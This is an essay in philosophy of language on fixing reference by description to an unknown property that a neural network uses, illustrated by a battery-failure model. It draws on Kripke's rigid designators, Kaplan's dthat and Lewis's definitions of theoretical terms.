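# Fixing reference by description to properties an overseer cannot grasp

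## The question, and what it means to grasp a property

People often refer to things they could not identify or explain. A doctor who writes "whatever is causing this rash" in a patient's notes refers to the cause, if the rash has a single cause. If a colleague later discovers that the cause is a mite, then the doctor was referring to the mite. This is reference by description, in which the speaker states a condition and the phrase refers to whatever meets it.

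Neural networks have given the practice a new use. A neural network is a program containing numbers, often billions of them, that a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs score well on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the workings of these models, notes at the start that the builders choose how a model learns but not what it learns. So a model may come to depend on some property of the world that nobody has noticed. An overseer, meaning a person or group that judges, questions or trains the model, may still want to refer to that property, perhaps to test for it or to train a second model to report it. The obvious phrase to use is "whatever the model is going by". The question is how much an overseer can achieve with a phrase like that.

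### A working example: the battery cells

In this invented example, a factory makes battery cells. Before each cell ships, a test bench charges and discharges it for an hour and logs its voltage and temperature. A neural network uses the log to predict whether the cell will fail within a year. Its predictions are very good, but the engineers cannot tell what they are based on. They have compared the network's output with every defect they know of, from dirt in the electrolyte to bad seals, and none matches. So they introduce the name "K" for whatever feature the network uses to predict failure.

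The engineers mean to refer to something about the cells themselves. One faulty oven leaves the cell material in a condition that makes failure likely, and this condition, which no one has a concept for, is the intended property. Unknown to the engineers, all the cells from that oven went to bench 4, which leaves its own faint trace in the voltage log. Having been measured on bench 4 is therefore a possible proxy, meaning a different property that satisfies the same description or agrees with the intended one on all the cases examined.

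Of 10,000 cells on record, 800 came from the faulty oven and so were tested on bench 4. Within the year, 720 of those failed, as did 46 of the other 9,200. A model that flagged cells by responding to the material condition would be right about 9,874 cells, and a model that responded to the bench instead would be right about the same ones. An engineer who suspected bench 4 could move some cells to another bench and see whether the predictions changed. An engineer who had never thought of the bench would have no reason to try this, and most proxies are harder to think of than a test bench.

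### Words for the two sides of the problem

Reference is the relation between an expression and what it stands for, its referent. The name "Venus", for example, refers to a planet. A definite description is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", such as "the bench that measured this cell". Bertrand Russell analysed "the F is G" as three claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in slightly adjusted form: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and everything that is F is G. The existence and uniqueness requirements also apply to K. "Whatever feature the model uses" is a definite description in a less strict form, and it works as intended only if there is exactly one such feature.

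The extension of a property is the collection of things that have it. Among the recorded cells, the material condition and having gone over bench 4 have the same extension of 800 cells, but they are still two properties. The difference shows up when we consider other possible situations, which philosophers call "possible worlds". A possible situation is a way things are or could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives a standard example. The phrase "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" in fact picks out Venus, but it might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. Likewise, the cells from the faulty oven might have gone to bench 2. In that possible situation, 800 cells have the condition and none of them has been near bench 4.

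Then there is the model. Between the log that goes in and the prediction that comes out, the network computes layer upon layer of intermediate numbers, its activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations that carries information. Researchers do not use the word consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses:

- a single neuron, that is, one unit of the network with one number as its activation;
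- a direction in activation space (take a layer's numbers as the coordinates of a point, and ask how far along a given line the point lies);
- an element of the "dictionary" that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns so as to rewrite activations as combinations of a few parts;
- a node in a circuit, a subnetwork that causes some piece of the model's behaviour.

All of these are inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a confusion that is worse for our purposes. People also use "feature" for the thing outside the model that the pattern tracks, so the word covers both a direction in activation space and the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal pattern the vehicle of a representation and what it represents the content.

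"Feature" here always means the pattern in the network. Such a pattern does not make a battery fail, so the engineers' wording needs correcting. They want K to name the property of cells tracked by the feature that the model uses to predict failure. This description first picks out a feature and then the property it tracks, and each step can go wrong separately. An engineer might locate the exact direction in activation space and still not know whether K is the material condition or the bench, because activation along that direction is high for the same 800 of the recorded cells either way. Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes a representation one of cats rather than of cat-shaped things, and Williams and colleagues count the corresponding question about AI models among the problems that philosophers could help with.

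Last, a training signal is whatever makes one candidate behaviour score better than another during training. For the battery model, it came from the records of which cells had failed. The condition-following model and the bench-following model score the same on those records, so the signal did not favour either one.

### Four ways of falling short of a property

To grasp a property is to have a concept of what it is, beyond a description that it happens to satisfy. Suppose a chemist writes "contains cobalt" on a whiteboard. Someone in the corridor can refer to containing cobalt as "the property on the whiteboard" with no idea what that property is. The word "grasp" is a metaphor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports the complaint that nobody has explained the relation it names. Philosophers also disagree about whether concepts are mental representations,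 abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words, and the definition above is meant to be neutral between these views. The definition has no sharp boundary, because a description of what something does can sometimes be enough. Someone who knows that a fuse is a thing that breaks the circuit when the current gets too high knows what a fuse is. A condition of the cell material is presumably different, because "it makes cells fail" leaves open what the condition is.

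The mildest shortfall is to lack a word. The encyclopedia cites Steven Pinker's observation that people seem able to form a new concept first and label it later. A technician may know well the slight tackiness of an electrode that has dried too fast, yet have no name for it. The remedy is to coin one, which is easy. The engineers have already done so by agreeing on "K", but it is less clear whether they have supplied anything more than a word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want people to invent words for machine concepts that people lack, but they add that being able to refer to such a concept is not the same as understanding it. A similar contrast runs through the philosopher Gareth Evans's work on names for individual things. According to *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025), Evans thought it easy to acquire a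 name but intellectually demanding to acquire an adequate idea of what bears it.

A person can also have the concept of a property but be unable to recognise its instances. Most people understand what it is for a cell to contain three parts per billion of iron, but almost nobody could tell whether a cell in front of them does. They lack a recognitional capacity, the ability to tell whether a given case has the property. How far this differs from lacking the concept depends on one's theory of concepts. If concepts are abilities, having the concept of a cat might just be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them, so someone who cannot pick out cats lacks part of the concept. If concepts are mental representations, a person can more easily have the concept without the recognitional capacity.

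People can also sort things by a property without being able to say what it is. With the model running beside them, the engineers can sort the flagged cells from the rest, but they could not say what they are sorting by. The philosopher Robert Brandom has compared the representations of animals to thermometers, which respond reliably to one condition of their surroundings but support no reasoning about it. The engineers seem to be in a similar position with respect to K, except that they rely on the model to detect it and could not sort the cells without it.

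A person can also lack the concept of a property altogether. By stipulation, the engineers lack the concept of the material condition. An instrument alone would not help them, because they would not know what to build it to measure. But nothing said so far rules out their learning the concept. A person in 1800 had no concept of a superconductor, but could have learned it from a suitable physics course, had one existed.

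Lacking a concept is different from being unable ever to acquire it. The standard account of this inability comes from McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn applies the idea to consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain, which he names "P", must make the brain the basis of consciousness, and that humans cannot form a concept of P.

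He follows the same procedure as the engineers. He introduces "P" by saying what the property does, then reasons about P for the rest of the paper while holding that no human being, himself included, can grasp it. He also explains why this is possible. A mind whose concepts were all copies of its perceptions could never conceive of atoms, but it might still notice that the physical world held something it could not explain, which is enough to frame a description. Many people dispute his claim about consciousness, but one can do so and still accept that the name makes sense.

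It is hard to tell a concept that people lack from one they could never have. Christopher Peacocke, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, observes that people may never acquire certain concepts because of their intellectual limitations, or because the sun will have destroyed them first. Only the intellectual limitations would be closure in McGinn's sense. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, sets aside limits of time and memory. Nobody could think through the distance between each grain of sand on earth and every other grain, but only because there are too many distances, each of which is easy to think about. As a test, he proposes that a truth is beyond us in principle if a creature that could represent it, and had also mastered our language, could not get it across to us however hard it tried.

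Hofweber applies the test to truths, but it carries over well enough to concepts. As a thought experiment, it gives the engineers no procedure for finding out whether they merely lack a concept or are closed to it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) adds a reason for caution about concluding that anyone is closed to a concept, since failing to get a psychological grip on something does not establish an inability to represent it. The battery example leaves open which situation the engineers are in. If they merely lack the concept, "K" is a placeholder that chemistry may one day make redundant, whereas if they are closed to it, they will only ever have a description of the property.

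### Three questions about a name like "K"

The engineers' description might not refer to anything. The model might combine forty weak cues, none of which deserves to be called the feature it uses. Or the number of features might depend on how researchers count them. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to a model get either more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones, depending on their own choices, and have no principled basis for preferring one result. They doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. If it has none, the engineers need some justification for describing "the" feature, which assumes there is exactly one.

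*Does it refer to the intended property?* The engineers can say many true things about K without settling this question. They can say that most cells with K fail, that 800 of the cells on record have it, and that the faulty oven made all 800. These claims hold whether K is the condition of the material or the fact of having gone over bench 4. The engineers meant the condition of the material, but their description mentions only what the model uses.

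*Can anyone use the reference to train or check a model?* Suppose K exists and is the material condition, as the engineers hoped. They now want a second model that answers "does this cell have K?" at another factory, with other benches. To train it, they need something that scores a right answer above a wrong one, but they cannot tell by examining a cell which answer is right. This difficulty remains even if the name refers to exactly what they meant. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study how to get a model to report what it has learned about the world when people cannot check the report, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

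## Fixing a reference and giving a meaning: Kripke's names and Kaplan's dthat

The engineers at the battery factory introduced "K" with the description "the property of cells tracked by the feature that the model uses to predict failure", or "the property the model uses" for short. They may have meant "K" as an abbreviation, with the same meaning as the description and interchangeable with it. Or they may have used the description only to pick out the property that "K" names, without intending "K" to mean the same as the description.

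Whether the engineers used the description to fix the reference of "K" or to give its meaning matters only when they talk about how things might have been. One of them says, "If we had trained the network on temperature alone, it would have missed K." This is sensible and perhaps true. But if we replace "K" with the description, she seems to be saying that the network would have missed the property it used, which sounds like a contradiction.

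### The modal argument

In *Naming and Necessity*, his lectures of 1970, Saul Kripke distinguishes using a description to give a name's meaning from using it to fix the name's reference. He was arguing against a view, which he traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a single description both gives a name's meaning and fixes its reference. The course notes *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* explain the older view's appeal. If someone stipulates that "Hesperus" is to name the second planet from the sun, the stipulation seems to give the name a meaning and a bearer at once.

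Kripke's counterexample is the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs". If "Aristotle" means "the last great philosopher of antiquity", then on Russell's analysis the sentence means that exactly one person was last among the great philosophers of antiquity, and that any such person was fond of dogs. If Aristotle was in fact the last, the two sentences are either both true or both false. But Aristotle could have become a doctor like his father, and the last great philosopher could have been somebody else, who could not stand dogs. Whether "Aristotle was fond of dogs" correctly describes that situation depends on how Aristotle felt about dogs, whereas the sentence with the description is false of it because the other man disliked them.

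Swapping the name and the description here changes which possible situations the sentence correctly describes. That could not happen if the two had the same meaning. In Kripke's terminology, the name, unlike the description, is a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which it refers to anything.

This argument allows that a description first settled who "Aristotle" refers to. Kripke recalls that in the early 1960s he may have been content to stop there. He later denied that descriptions even fix the reference of most ordinary names, which he thinks pass from speaker to speaker along a historical chain. That claim is not a problem for "K", because the engineers introduced the name themselves, by description.

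Some of Kripke's examples, such as the standard metre, are like this too. Suppose someone introduces "one metre" as a name for the length that a certain stick in Paris, S, has at a certain time. The description picks out a length, and "one metre" names that length even in situations where S has a different one. If someone had heated S at that time, S would have been longer than a metre, but a metre would have been the same length. So "one metre" does not mean "the length of S".

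The second example is Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier worked out in 1846 that an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and Kripke supposes that Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whichever planet was responsible. If Neptune had been knocked off course long before, it would not have disturbed Uranus's orbit, but it would still have been Neptune. Similarly, the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders. That man might have died in childhood, and then Jack the Ripper would have killed nobody.

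The three cases differ in how much people knew about what they had named. Anyone could go and look at the stick. Astronomers found Neptune with a telescope soon after the prediction, whereas the police never established who the Ripper was. "K" is at present more like "Jack the Ripper". (Whoever introduces such a name also seems to know without looking that S is a metre long, although S might not have been, and Keith Donnellan questioned whether Le Verrier's stipulation gave him any knowledge about the planet itself.)

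The engineers can talk about K in other possible situations even if they would not recognise it there. Kripke thinks we specify possible worlds when we describe them, and that it is a mistake to picture them as distant countries we inspect through a telescope, trying to make out who is who. Someone can say "suppose Nixon had lost the election" without first giving a test for spotting Nixon among the losers. In the same way, an engineer can say "suppose these cells had K and we had never built the network" and be talking about that very property, whether or not she could detect it.

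A defender of the older view can try to keep the description as the name's meaning but read it as standing outside the "would have". The engineer's remark then becomes "the property the model uses is such that, if we had trained the network on temperature alone, it would have missed it", which is what she meant. Kripke allows that this explains some of the evidence. But "Aristotle was fond of dogs" contains no "would" or "might" for a description to stand outside, and we can still ask which possible situations the sentence correctly describes. The defender's other option is to add the word "actual" to the description. The work of the philosopher David Kaplan helps show what that word does.

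### Character and content

Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, starts from words like "I", "yesterday" and "that". Suppose that Ana says "I was insulted yesterday" on Tuesday, and Ben says the same words on Wednesday. Ana has said that Ana was insulted on Monday. Ben has said that Ben was insulted on Tuesday. Kaplan calls what each of them said the content. Yet in another sense the words mean the same both times, since anyone who knows English knows that "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "yesterday" to the day before. Kaplan calls this kind of meaning the character. One can think of both as functions:

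- character takes a context (a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world) to a content;
- content takes a circumstance (a time and a possible world) to an extension, which for a sentence is true or false and for a name is the thing it refers to.

The context is the situation in which someone speaks, and the circumstance is the situation in which we evaluate whether what they said is true. Confusing the two leads to absurd results. Suppose the rule "the speaker" were part of what Ana says with "I do not exist". What she said would then be true of a situation only if the person speaking in that situation did not exist, which is impossible, so Ana could not have failed to exist. The logician Hans Reichenbach held that "I" means the same as "the person who utters this token", where a token is a particular utterance of a word. Kaplan points out that, on this view, I would not exist if nobody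 uttered this token. The rule for "I" fixes its reference in the context but is not part of what is said. Kaplan takes the phrase "fixing the reference" from Kripke, and thinks the point is easier to see with "I" than with names.

Kaplan calls a term directly referential if its content is just the thing it refers to. This is a stronger condition than being rigid. For example, the phrase "the number n such that either snow is slight and n² = 9, or snow is not slight and 2² = n + 1" is rigid, because among the natural numbers it picks out 3 whether or not snow is slight. But it isn't directly referential, because its content is a complicated condition that 3 satisfies in every case, not the number 3 itself.

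In a 1970 paper, Kaplan invented the word "dthat" (pronounced almost exactly like "that"), which turns any description into a directly referential term. When someone points at a man and says "that man is suspicious", the pointing determines who the remark is about but is not part of the remark. With "dthat", a description replaces the pointing. Suppose that on 1 March an engineer says "cell 5,017 has dthat[the property the model uses]". In that context, 1 March in the actual world, the description picks out the material condition left by the faulty oven, although she doesn't know this. That condition is the content of the term, so what she has said is true of any possible situation in which cell 5,017 has the condition, even if nobody in that situation ever built a network.

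### Understanding the rule without grasping the property

The engineer fully understands the character of her phrase, the rule that leads from a context to a property. She wrote the description, she knows what a network is and what failing within a year means, and she could explain what would make a property the referent in any given context. But the content of her phrase is a property she has no concept of, and she does not know enough about the context to identify it using the rule.

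This looks odd only if direct reference requires close acquaintance with the thing, and Kaplan argues that it does not. He imagines a kidnapped heiress, locked in the boot of a car, who doesn't know what time it is or where she is. When she thinks "it is quiet here now", she still refers directly to a particular place and time. Kaplan's later remarks are more hesitant about whether this gives her, or the engineer, a real thought about the thing referred to.

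Kaplan also describes identical twins, Castor and Pollux, raised so alike that they are in the same state of mind. Each says "my brother was born before I was", and one is right and the other wrong. Similarly, imagine a second factory where everything looks to the engineers just as it does at the first, but the network has been following the trace of bench 4 all along. These engineers introduce "K" in the same words and for the same reasons, and they understand those words equally well, but they have named the fact of having gone over a test bench. Neither group could work out from their understanding of the name which factory they work in. However carefully they worded the stipulation, they would have to investigate the model and the cells to find out.

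### Two readings of "dthat"

In "Afterthoughts", an essay that he later added to *Demonstratives*, Kaplan concedes that he had used "dthat" in two ways without keeping them apart.

Kaplan originally had in mind the reading above, in which the description works like a pointing finger. It fixes the referent but is not part of the content, which is the referent alone. On this reading, an engineer who says that a cell has dthat[the property the model uses] has said nothing about the model.

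On the other reading, "dthat" is an operator that combines with the description to make a longer phrase, and the description stays in the content. Even when we ask about another possible situation, this content picks out whatever satisfies the description in the situation where the speaker spoke. The phrase is therefore rigid, but it is not directly referential, because its content is still a description with a rigidifying device attached. "The actual F" is the ordinary English example of such a rigidified description. Kaplan grants that a follower of Frege can explain the rigidity of "Aristotle" in this way, by taking the name to mean something like "the actual pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great".

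Kaplan understandably ran the operator and pointing readings of "dthat" together. His formal system represents a content by the function from circumstances to referents, and on both readings that function gives the same referent in every circumstance. Similarly, "4 × (5 + 4) + 8 × (7 − 2) + 6" and "82" both determine 82, although only the first contains a calculation. Kaplan thinks the operator reading fits his formal system better and the pointing reading fits most of his prose. He adds that he once thought his views inconsistent but now denies it.

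The choice makes no difference when describing batteries in other possible situations, because a sentence containing "dthat" is true of the same situations either way. It does affect what a speaker has said and what someone would have to believe to agree with her.

### What happens when the engineers retrain the model

On 1 March the model predicts failure from the material condition. In June the engineers retrain it from scratch on the old records, in which the condition can't be distinguished from the trace that bench 4 leaves. By July it predicts failure from that trace instead. Now suppose the engineers had originally trained the model on temperature alone, and that by 1 March it had learned to predict failure from how fast a cell warms up in its first ten minutes.

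Let u(t, w) be the property that the model uses at time t in possible world w, and let @ be the actual world. In Kaplan's formal rules, the operator "actually" replaces the world being asked about with the speaker's world and leaves the time unchanged. "Now" replaces the time with the speaker's time and leaves the world unchanged, and "dthat" replaces both. The table applies these rules to phrases that an engineer uses on 1 March.

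| Phrase, as used on 1 March | Referent at time t in world w | March, as things are | July, as things are | March, counterfactual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the property the model uses | u(t, w) | material condition | test bench | early warming |
| the property the model actually uses | u(t, @) | material condition | test bench | material condition |
| the property the model actually uses on 1 March | u(1 March, @) | material condition | material condition | material condition |
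| dthat[the property the model uses] | u(1 March, @) | material condition | material condition | material condition |

In the second row, "actually" ties the phrase to the actual world but not to a time, so the phrase can pick out one thing in March and another in July, when the model uses something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes rigidity across possible worlds from rigidity across times. Kripke's example specifies a time, since the metre was to be the stick's length at a particular time.

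The difference can change whether a prediction is true. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 cells in July, of which 100 come from the faulty oven, and 250 of the 1,000 go over bench 4. An engineer predicts in March that 100 of July's cells will have K. She is right if "K" names the material condition, but wrong if it abbreviates either of the first two phrases in the table, because then 250 cells have K.

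Ordinary English doesn't separate these cases as clearly as the table does. Kaplan mentions a more traditional view on which the present tense already contains a hidden "now". On that view, "the property the model actually uses", said in March, refers to the property the model uses in March. It would be unwise to rely on this in a written procedure that people will still be reading after the model changes.

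All four rows describe a single use of each phrase, on 1 March. Even a dthat-term can refer to something else when it is used again in a new context. If an engineer uses "dthat[the property the model uses]" in July, she refers to the test bench. Kaplan notes that a dthat-term keeps its referent across circumstances but not across contexts. Keeping it across both requires what he calls a dubbing. Someone says "let's call the Governor 'Bozo'", and from then on "Bozo" refers to that man, whoever is speaking and whoever has since become governor. The engineers did this with "K". If they dubbed the property in March, "K" still names the material condition when they use it in July. But the checklist instruction "test each cell for whatever the model is using" involves no dubbing, so the property to test for changes when the model starts using a different one.

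A description is stable in the same way as a name if it includes a date or mentions a frozen copy, as in "the property that the copy saved on 1 March actually uses". The copy is also useful in practice, because if the engineers overwrote the March network without keeping one, "K" would still refer to the material condition, but they could no longer study the network to find out what K is. Even with the copy they still need "actually", because in the counterfactual case the copy saved on 1 March would have used early warming.

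### What other people would have to believe

If "the property the copy saved on 1 March actually uses" has the same referent as "K" in every case, perhaps the older view was nearly right, and "K" means the same as that phrase. The philosopher Scott Soames, who has argued at length against descriptive theories of names, objects that replacing one with the other can change whether a report of what someone believes is true.

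In a possible situation where nobody ever builds the network, a chemist cuts open cell 5,017, sees the material condition under a microscope and concludes that the cell has it. Her colleagues call the condition something else, but we can still say that she would have believed that cell 5,017 had K. If we replace the name with the rigidified description, we are saying that she would have believed that the cell had the property which a certain network uses in the actual world, meaning ours. But she has never thought about our world, which to her is only an unrealised possibility. The report with "K" is true and the report with the description seems false, so the two do not mean the same. Soames similarly argues that people in other possible situations could believe that Aristotle was a philosopher without believing anything about our world.

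A descriptivist can reply that belief reports are looser than this, since we often change people's words when we report them. In an example Kaplan takes from Frege, Dr. Lauben says "I have been wounded". We can correctly report that he said he had been wounded, although he did not use the word "he". The descriptivist may likewise say that the report about the chemist is true as long as her belief concerns the right property and she has some suitable way of picking it out. The microscope gives her one. The words "the network" and "actual" belong to our way of picking out the property, and we do not attribute them to her. David Chalmers has defended a view of roughly this kind.

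The reply seems to meet the objection, but it gives up the older view's promise of a description that gives the meaning of the name for everyone who uses it. On the revised view, the chemist and the engineers may have different descriptions in mind, and the property is what their beliefs have in common. The same difficulty arises if the word "K" spreads to a sister plant, where a technician learns it from a spreadsheet column and has never heard of the network. Kaplan challenges theories of this sort by asking how a rule that speakers do not know could be part of what they say. The challenge has little force against the engineers, who know their rule because they wrote it. It has more force in the technician's case, because it is hard to believe that every entry in his spreadsheet is a claim about a neural network.

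The engineers don't need the description to give the meaning of "K". They needed it only to settle, on 1 March, which property they were naming. Whether it succeeded depends on whether exactly one property satisfied it that day, and the chemist and the technician don't affect that.

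## What a description must do to single out one property

Le Verrier could single out Neptune by description fairly easily because planets are few and far apart, and none is a more general version of another. Properties are harder to separate. A single battery cell has a mass, a colour, a place of manufacture and countless other properties at once, and observing the cell does not isolate any one of them. The engineers' stipulation about "K" works only if some property satisfies their description, only one does, and it is the kind of property they had in mind.

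### A role and the property that fills it

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis asks how scientists can introduce a new term using only old words to explain it. He answers that their theory describes a role, and the term names whatever fills it. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he gives the example of a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and explains that X, Y and Z plotted to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but everyone can follow the story because they understand the rest of it. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

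The engineers' theory is much shorter. It states that K is a property of cells, and that the feature the March model uses to predict failure tracks K. If we call this T[K] and put a variable in place of the name, we get T[x], a condition that a given property may or may not meet. We can then write:

- ∃x T[x], or "at least one property meets the condition". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
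- ∃y ∀x (T[x] ↔ x = y), or "exactly one property meets it".
- K = the x such that T[x], which is Lewis's definition of "K".

If exactly one property meets the condition T[x], "K" names that property, and otherwise "K" names nothing. Suppose a chemist later shows that the one property meeting T[x] is a state C of the electrode. It then follows logically that K is C, without any further hypothesis.

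Lewis's example of a term with nothing to name is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Another is "Vulcan", the name of a nonexistent planet that Le Verrier used to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Such words still have a meaning, since we know what they would have named if the theory had been right. "K" may also have a meaning but name nothing if the model adds up forty weak cues.

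A description can also be slightly wrong. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but Lewis thinks the names should go to whoever comes nearest to fitting it, as long as they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. By the same rule, "K" could still name the material condition if the model used something else for a few cells. Lewis admits that "near enough" is hard to analyse, and it is probably harder to judge for a neural network than for the detective's story.

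In the remaining case, several properties fit. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed that the terms of such a theory name the members of one of the fitting sets, without settling which. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* rejects this because any choice between the sets would be arbitrary, and concludes that the terms name nothing. Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope for a unique fit. He may be right about physics, where a theory imposes many conditions on the things it names, but the engineers' theory imposes very few.

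### Rivals that fit all the recorded cells

The material condition and bench 4 coincide on every recorded cell. This can prevent "K" from having a unique referent, depending on how K is defined. If the engineers had defined K as "the property that divides the recorded cells just as the model's feature does", both the condition and the bench would fit, and on Lewis's account "K" would name neither.

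Their actual description is better because "tracks" can mean that the feature's activation would change if the cell were different in that respect, and not only that the two matched in past cases. In March, by stipulation, a cell with the condition would still have produced a high activation on bench 2, so the feature tracks the condition and not the bench. The engineers don't know this, but they could find it out by experiment. If a description really fitted two properties, no experiment would help, and they would have to rewrite it.

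There are more than two candidates to test. The table shows four properties that agree on every recorded cell.

| Property | Condition and bench 4 (800 cells) | Condition, other bench (0 cells) | Bench 4, no condition (0 cells) | Neither (9,200 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the condition | yes | yes | no | no |
| went over bench 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| both | yes | no | no | no |
| either | yes | yes | yes | no |

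To decide between them, the engineers would have to produce the missing cells, by sending some from the faulty oven to bench 2 and some sound ones to bench 4, and then see which produce a high activation. But the number of rivals grows quickly with the number of traits that always occur together on the record. If there are m such traits, they have 2^m possible combinations, of which the engineers have seen two, so 2^(2^m − 2) properties agree on every recorded cell. Having been through the faulty oven is a third trait of the same 800 cells, which raises the number from 4 to 64, and a fourth trait would raise it to 16,384. Most of these properties are absurd things to mean by "K", but the engineers' description doesn't rule them out. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that only one variable fits, but they need assumptions about how the data arose.

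Other candidates for the property "K" names lie along the causal path from the oven to the prediction. The oven leaves the condition in the material, the condition bends the voltage curve in the log, and the bend raises the activation. The engineers have already corrected their wording so that "K" names a property of cells, not the feature inside the network. But having the condition, having produced a bent curve and having raised the activation are all properties of cells, and one could say the feature tracks any of them.

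When something goes wrong, a cell can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a loose cable can bend the curve of a sound cell, which raises the activation even though the cell lacks the condition. If K is the property of raising the activation, the model can never be wrong about K, and a second model that the engineers train to detect K ought to reproduce the first model's mistakes about the condition.

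Stricter experiments make this worse. The activation changes when the engineers alter the log and leave the cell alone, but not when they alter the cell and feed the network the old log. So the more precisely they identify what causes the feature to activate, the closer that cause will be to the network, but they wanted to name something in the cell.

### What kind of property

The engineers can add to the description that K is a physical condition of the cell's material. This rules out the bench, the log and the activation. It also helps if the model had been following the bench, because "K" would then name nothing, whereas under the old wording it would have named the bench.

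*How to Define Theoretical Terms* describes the general trade-off. A stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. For example, the engineers also believe that K causes failures, and they could include this in the description or leave it as a belief about whatever K turns out to be. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) says the main puzzle about terms already in scientific use is that nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong to the definition. The engineers can decide this because they are writing the definition themselves.

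"A physical condition of the material" still leaves open how broad a condition they mean. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny raised this difficulty for theories on which a word gets its reference through causal contact with a sample. Someone points at an animal and says "let's call that kind of thing a tiger". The animal is a tiger, but it is also a mammal and a vertebrate, so the speaker is in causal contact with a member of all these kinds. She has to be naming it *as* a tiger and not *as* a mammal, and the contact alone can't explain why. Devitt and Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". They conclude that the speaker must also have in mind, perhaps unconsciously, some description of the sort of thing she is naming.

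The engineers have the same problem, though they use a model instead of a pointing finger. Suppose the faulty oven dries the electrode coating too fast, which is one of several ways a coating can dry badly. All 800 cells then have a coating that dried too fast and a coating that dried badly, and both properties are physical conditions of the material. At another factory, a damp room makes coatings dry too slowly. Those cells have K if "K" names the broader property, but not if it names the narrower one.

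A chemist who understood the condition could say how broadly she meant it. The engineers can do this only indirectly, for example by specifying the broadest condition of the material that makes cells fail and raises the activation. If the model also responds to slow drying, that would settle the question about the damp room. It is less clear that they meant this in March. Perhaps they had no particular breadth in mind, in which case they are deciding this for the first time with the new wording.

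The number of rivals also depends on what properties there are, which philosophers dispute. On one view, there is a property for every way of sorting things, actual or possible, so even having either the condition or a history of going over bench 4 is as much a property as having a mass. On the opposing view, which David Armstrong defended, there are few properties and science has to discover them. If properties are few, the description has fewer rivals to exclude, because "either" is probably not a property at all. But a combination of forty cues probably isn't one too, so there may be nothing for "K" to name. If properties are plentiful, the combination of cues is a property and "K" probably names something, but the description then has all the absurd rivals to exclude.

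Lewis later took a middle position, holding that properties are plentiful but only a minority are natural, meaning they mark real similarities between things. He thought a natural property is a better candidate for what a word means than an unnatural one. This helps to explain why nobody takes "K" to name "either". But the network's feature could in fact respond to "either", since the training scored the network only on its predictions. In that case, a preference for natural properties would give "K" a referent that the model does not use.

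### What it is for a property word to be rigid

Lewis points out that a description can pick out a property by accident, as with "the physical property detected by means of the instrument with catalog number 12345". Perhaps this names fluorescing in the ultraviolet, but it would have named something else if someone had numbered the instruments differently. Another easily missed rival is the property of *having whatever property that instrument detects*. This phrase can be read as another name for fluorescence. On the reading Lewis prefers in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, it names a different property, which belongs in each possible situation to the things that have whatever the instrument detects in that situation.

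For K, this rival is the property of having whatever the March model uses. The actual cells with this property are exactly those with the material condition, so no experiment on actual cells could distinguish the two properties. They differ only in other possible situations. For example, if the engineers had trained the model on temperature alone, the cells that warmed up early would have had the rival property, whether or not they had the material condition.

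The same ambiguity underlies an objection to calling property words rigid. A rigid term has to keep the same referent, so "honeybee" can't rigidly designate the world's honeybees, because there might have been different ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers say it designates the kind, which stays the same whichever bees there are. The description "the biological species typically farmed for honey" looks non-rigid, since people might have farmed some other species. But Devitt asks what makes it a non-rigid designator of the honeybee species rather than a rigid designator of the property of being the species typically farmed for honey.

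If any descriptive phrase can designate a constant property in this way, then every general term is rigid, and calling a term "rigid" no longer distinguishes it from any other. Besson, in *Rigidity, Natural Kind Terms and Metasemantics*, quotes Stephen Schwartz's comparison with "a club of which all are automatically members". The objection matters to the engineers because they need "K" to keep the same referent when the referent of "the property the model uses" changes.

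Devitt and Sterelny define rigidity for general terms by what a term applies to, rather than what it designates. A term applies rigidly if, whenever it applies to something in the actual world, it applies to that thing in every possible world where the thing exists. "Honeybee" passes this test, assuming no honeybee could have been a dragonfly, but "livestock" fails because a cow might have lived wild. Besson objects that "caterpillar" also fails, although it is a natural kind term, and that "tiger or lemon" passes, although it isn't one. The test does not suit "K" either. Cell 5,017 would not have had the material condition if it had gone through a different oven, so "has K" does not apply to it rigidly, even though "K" names the same condition whichever cells have it.

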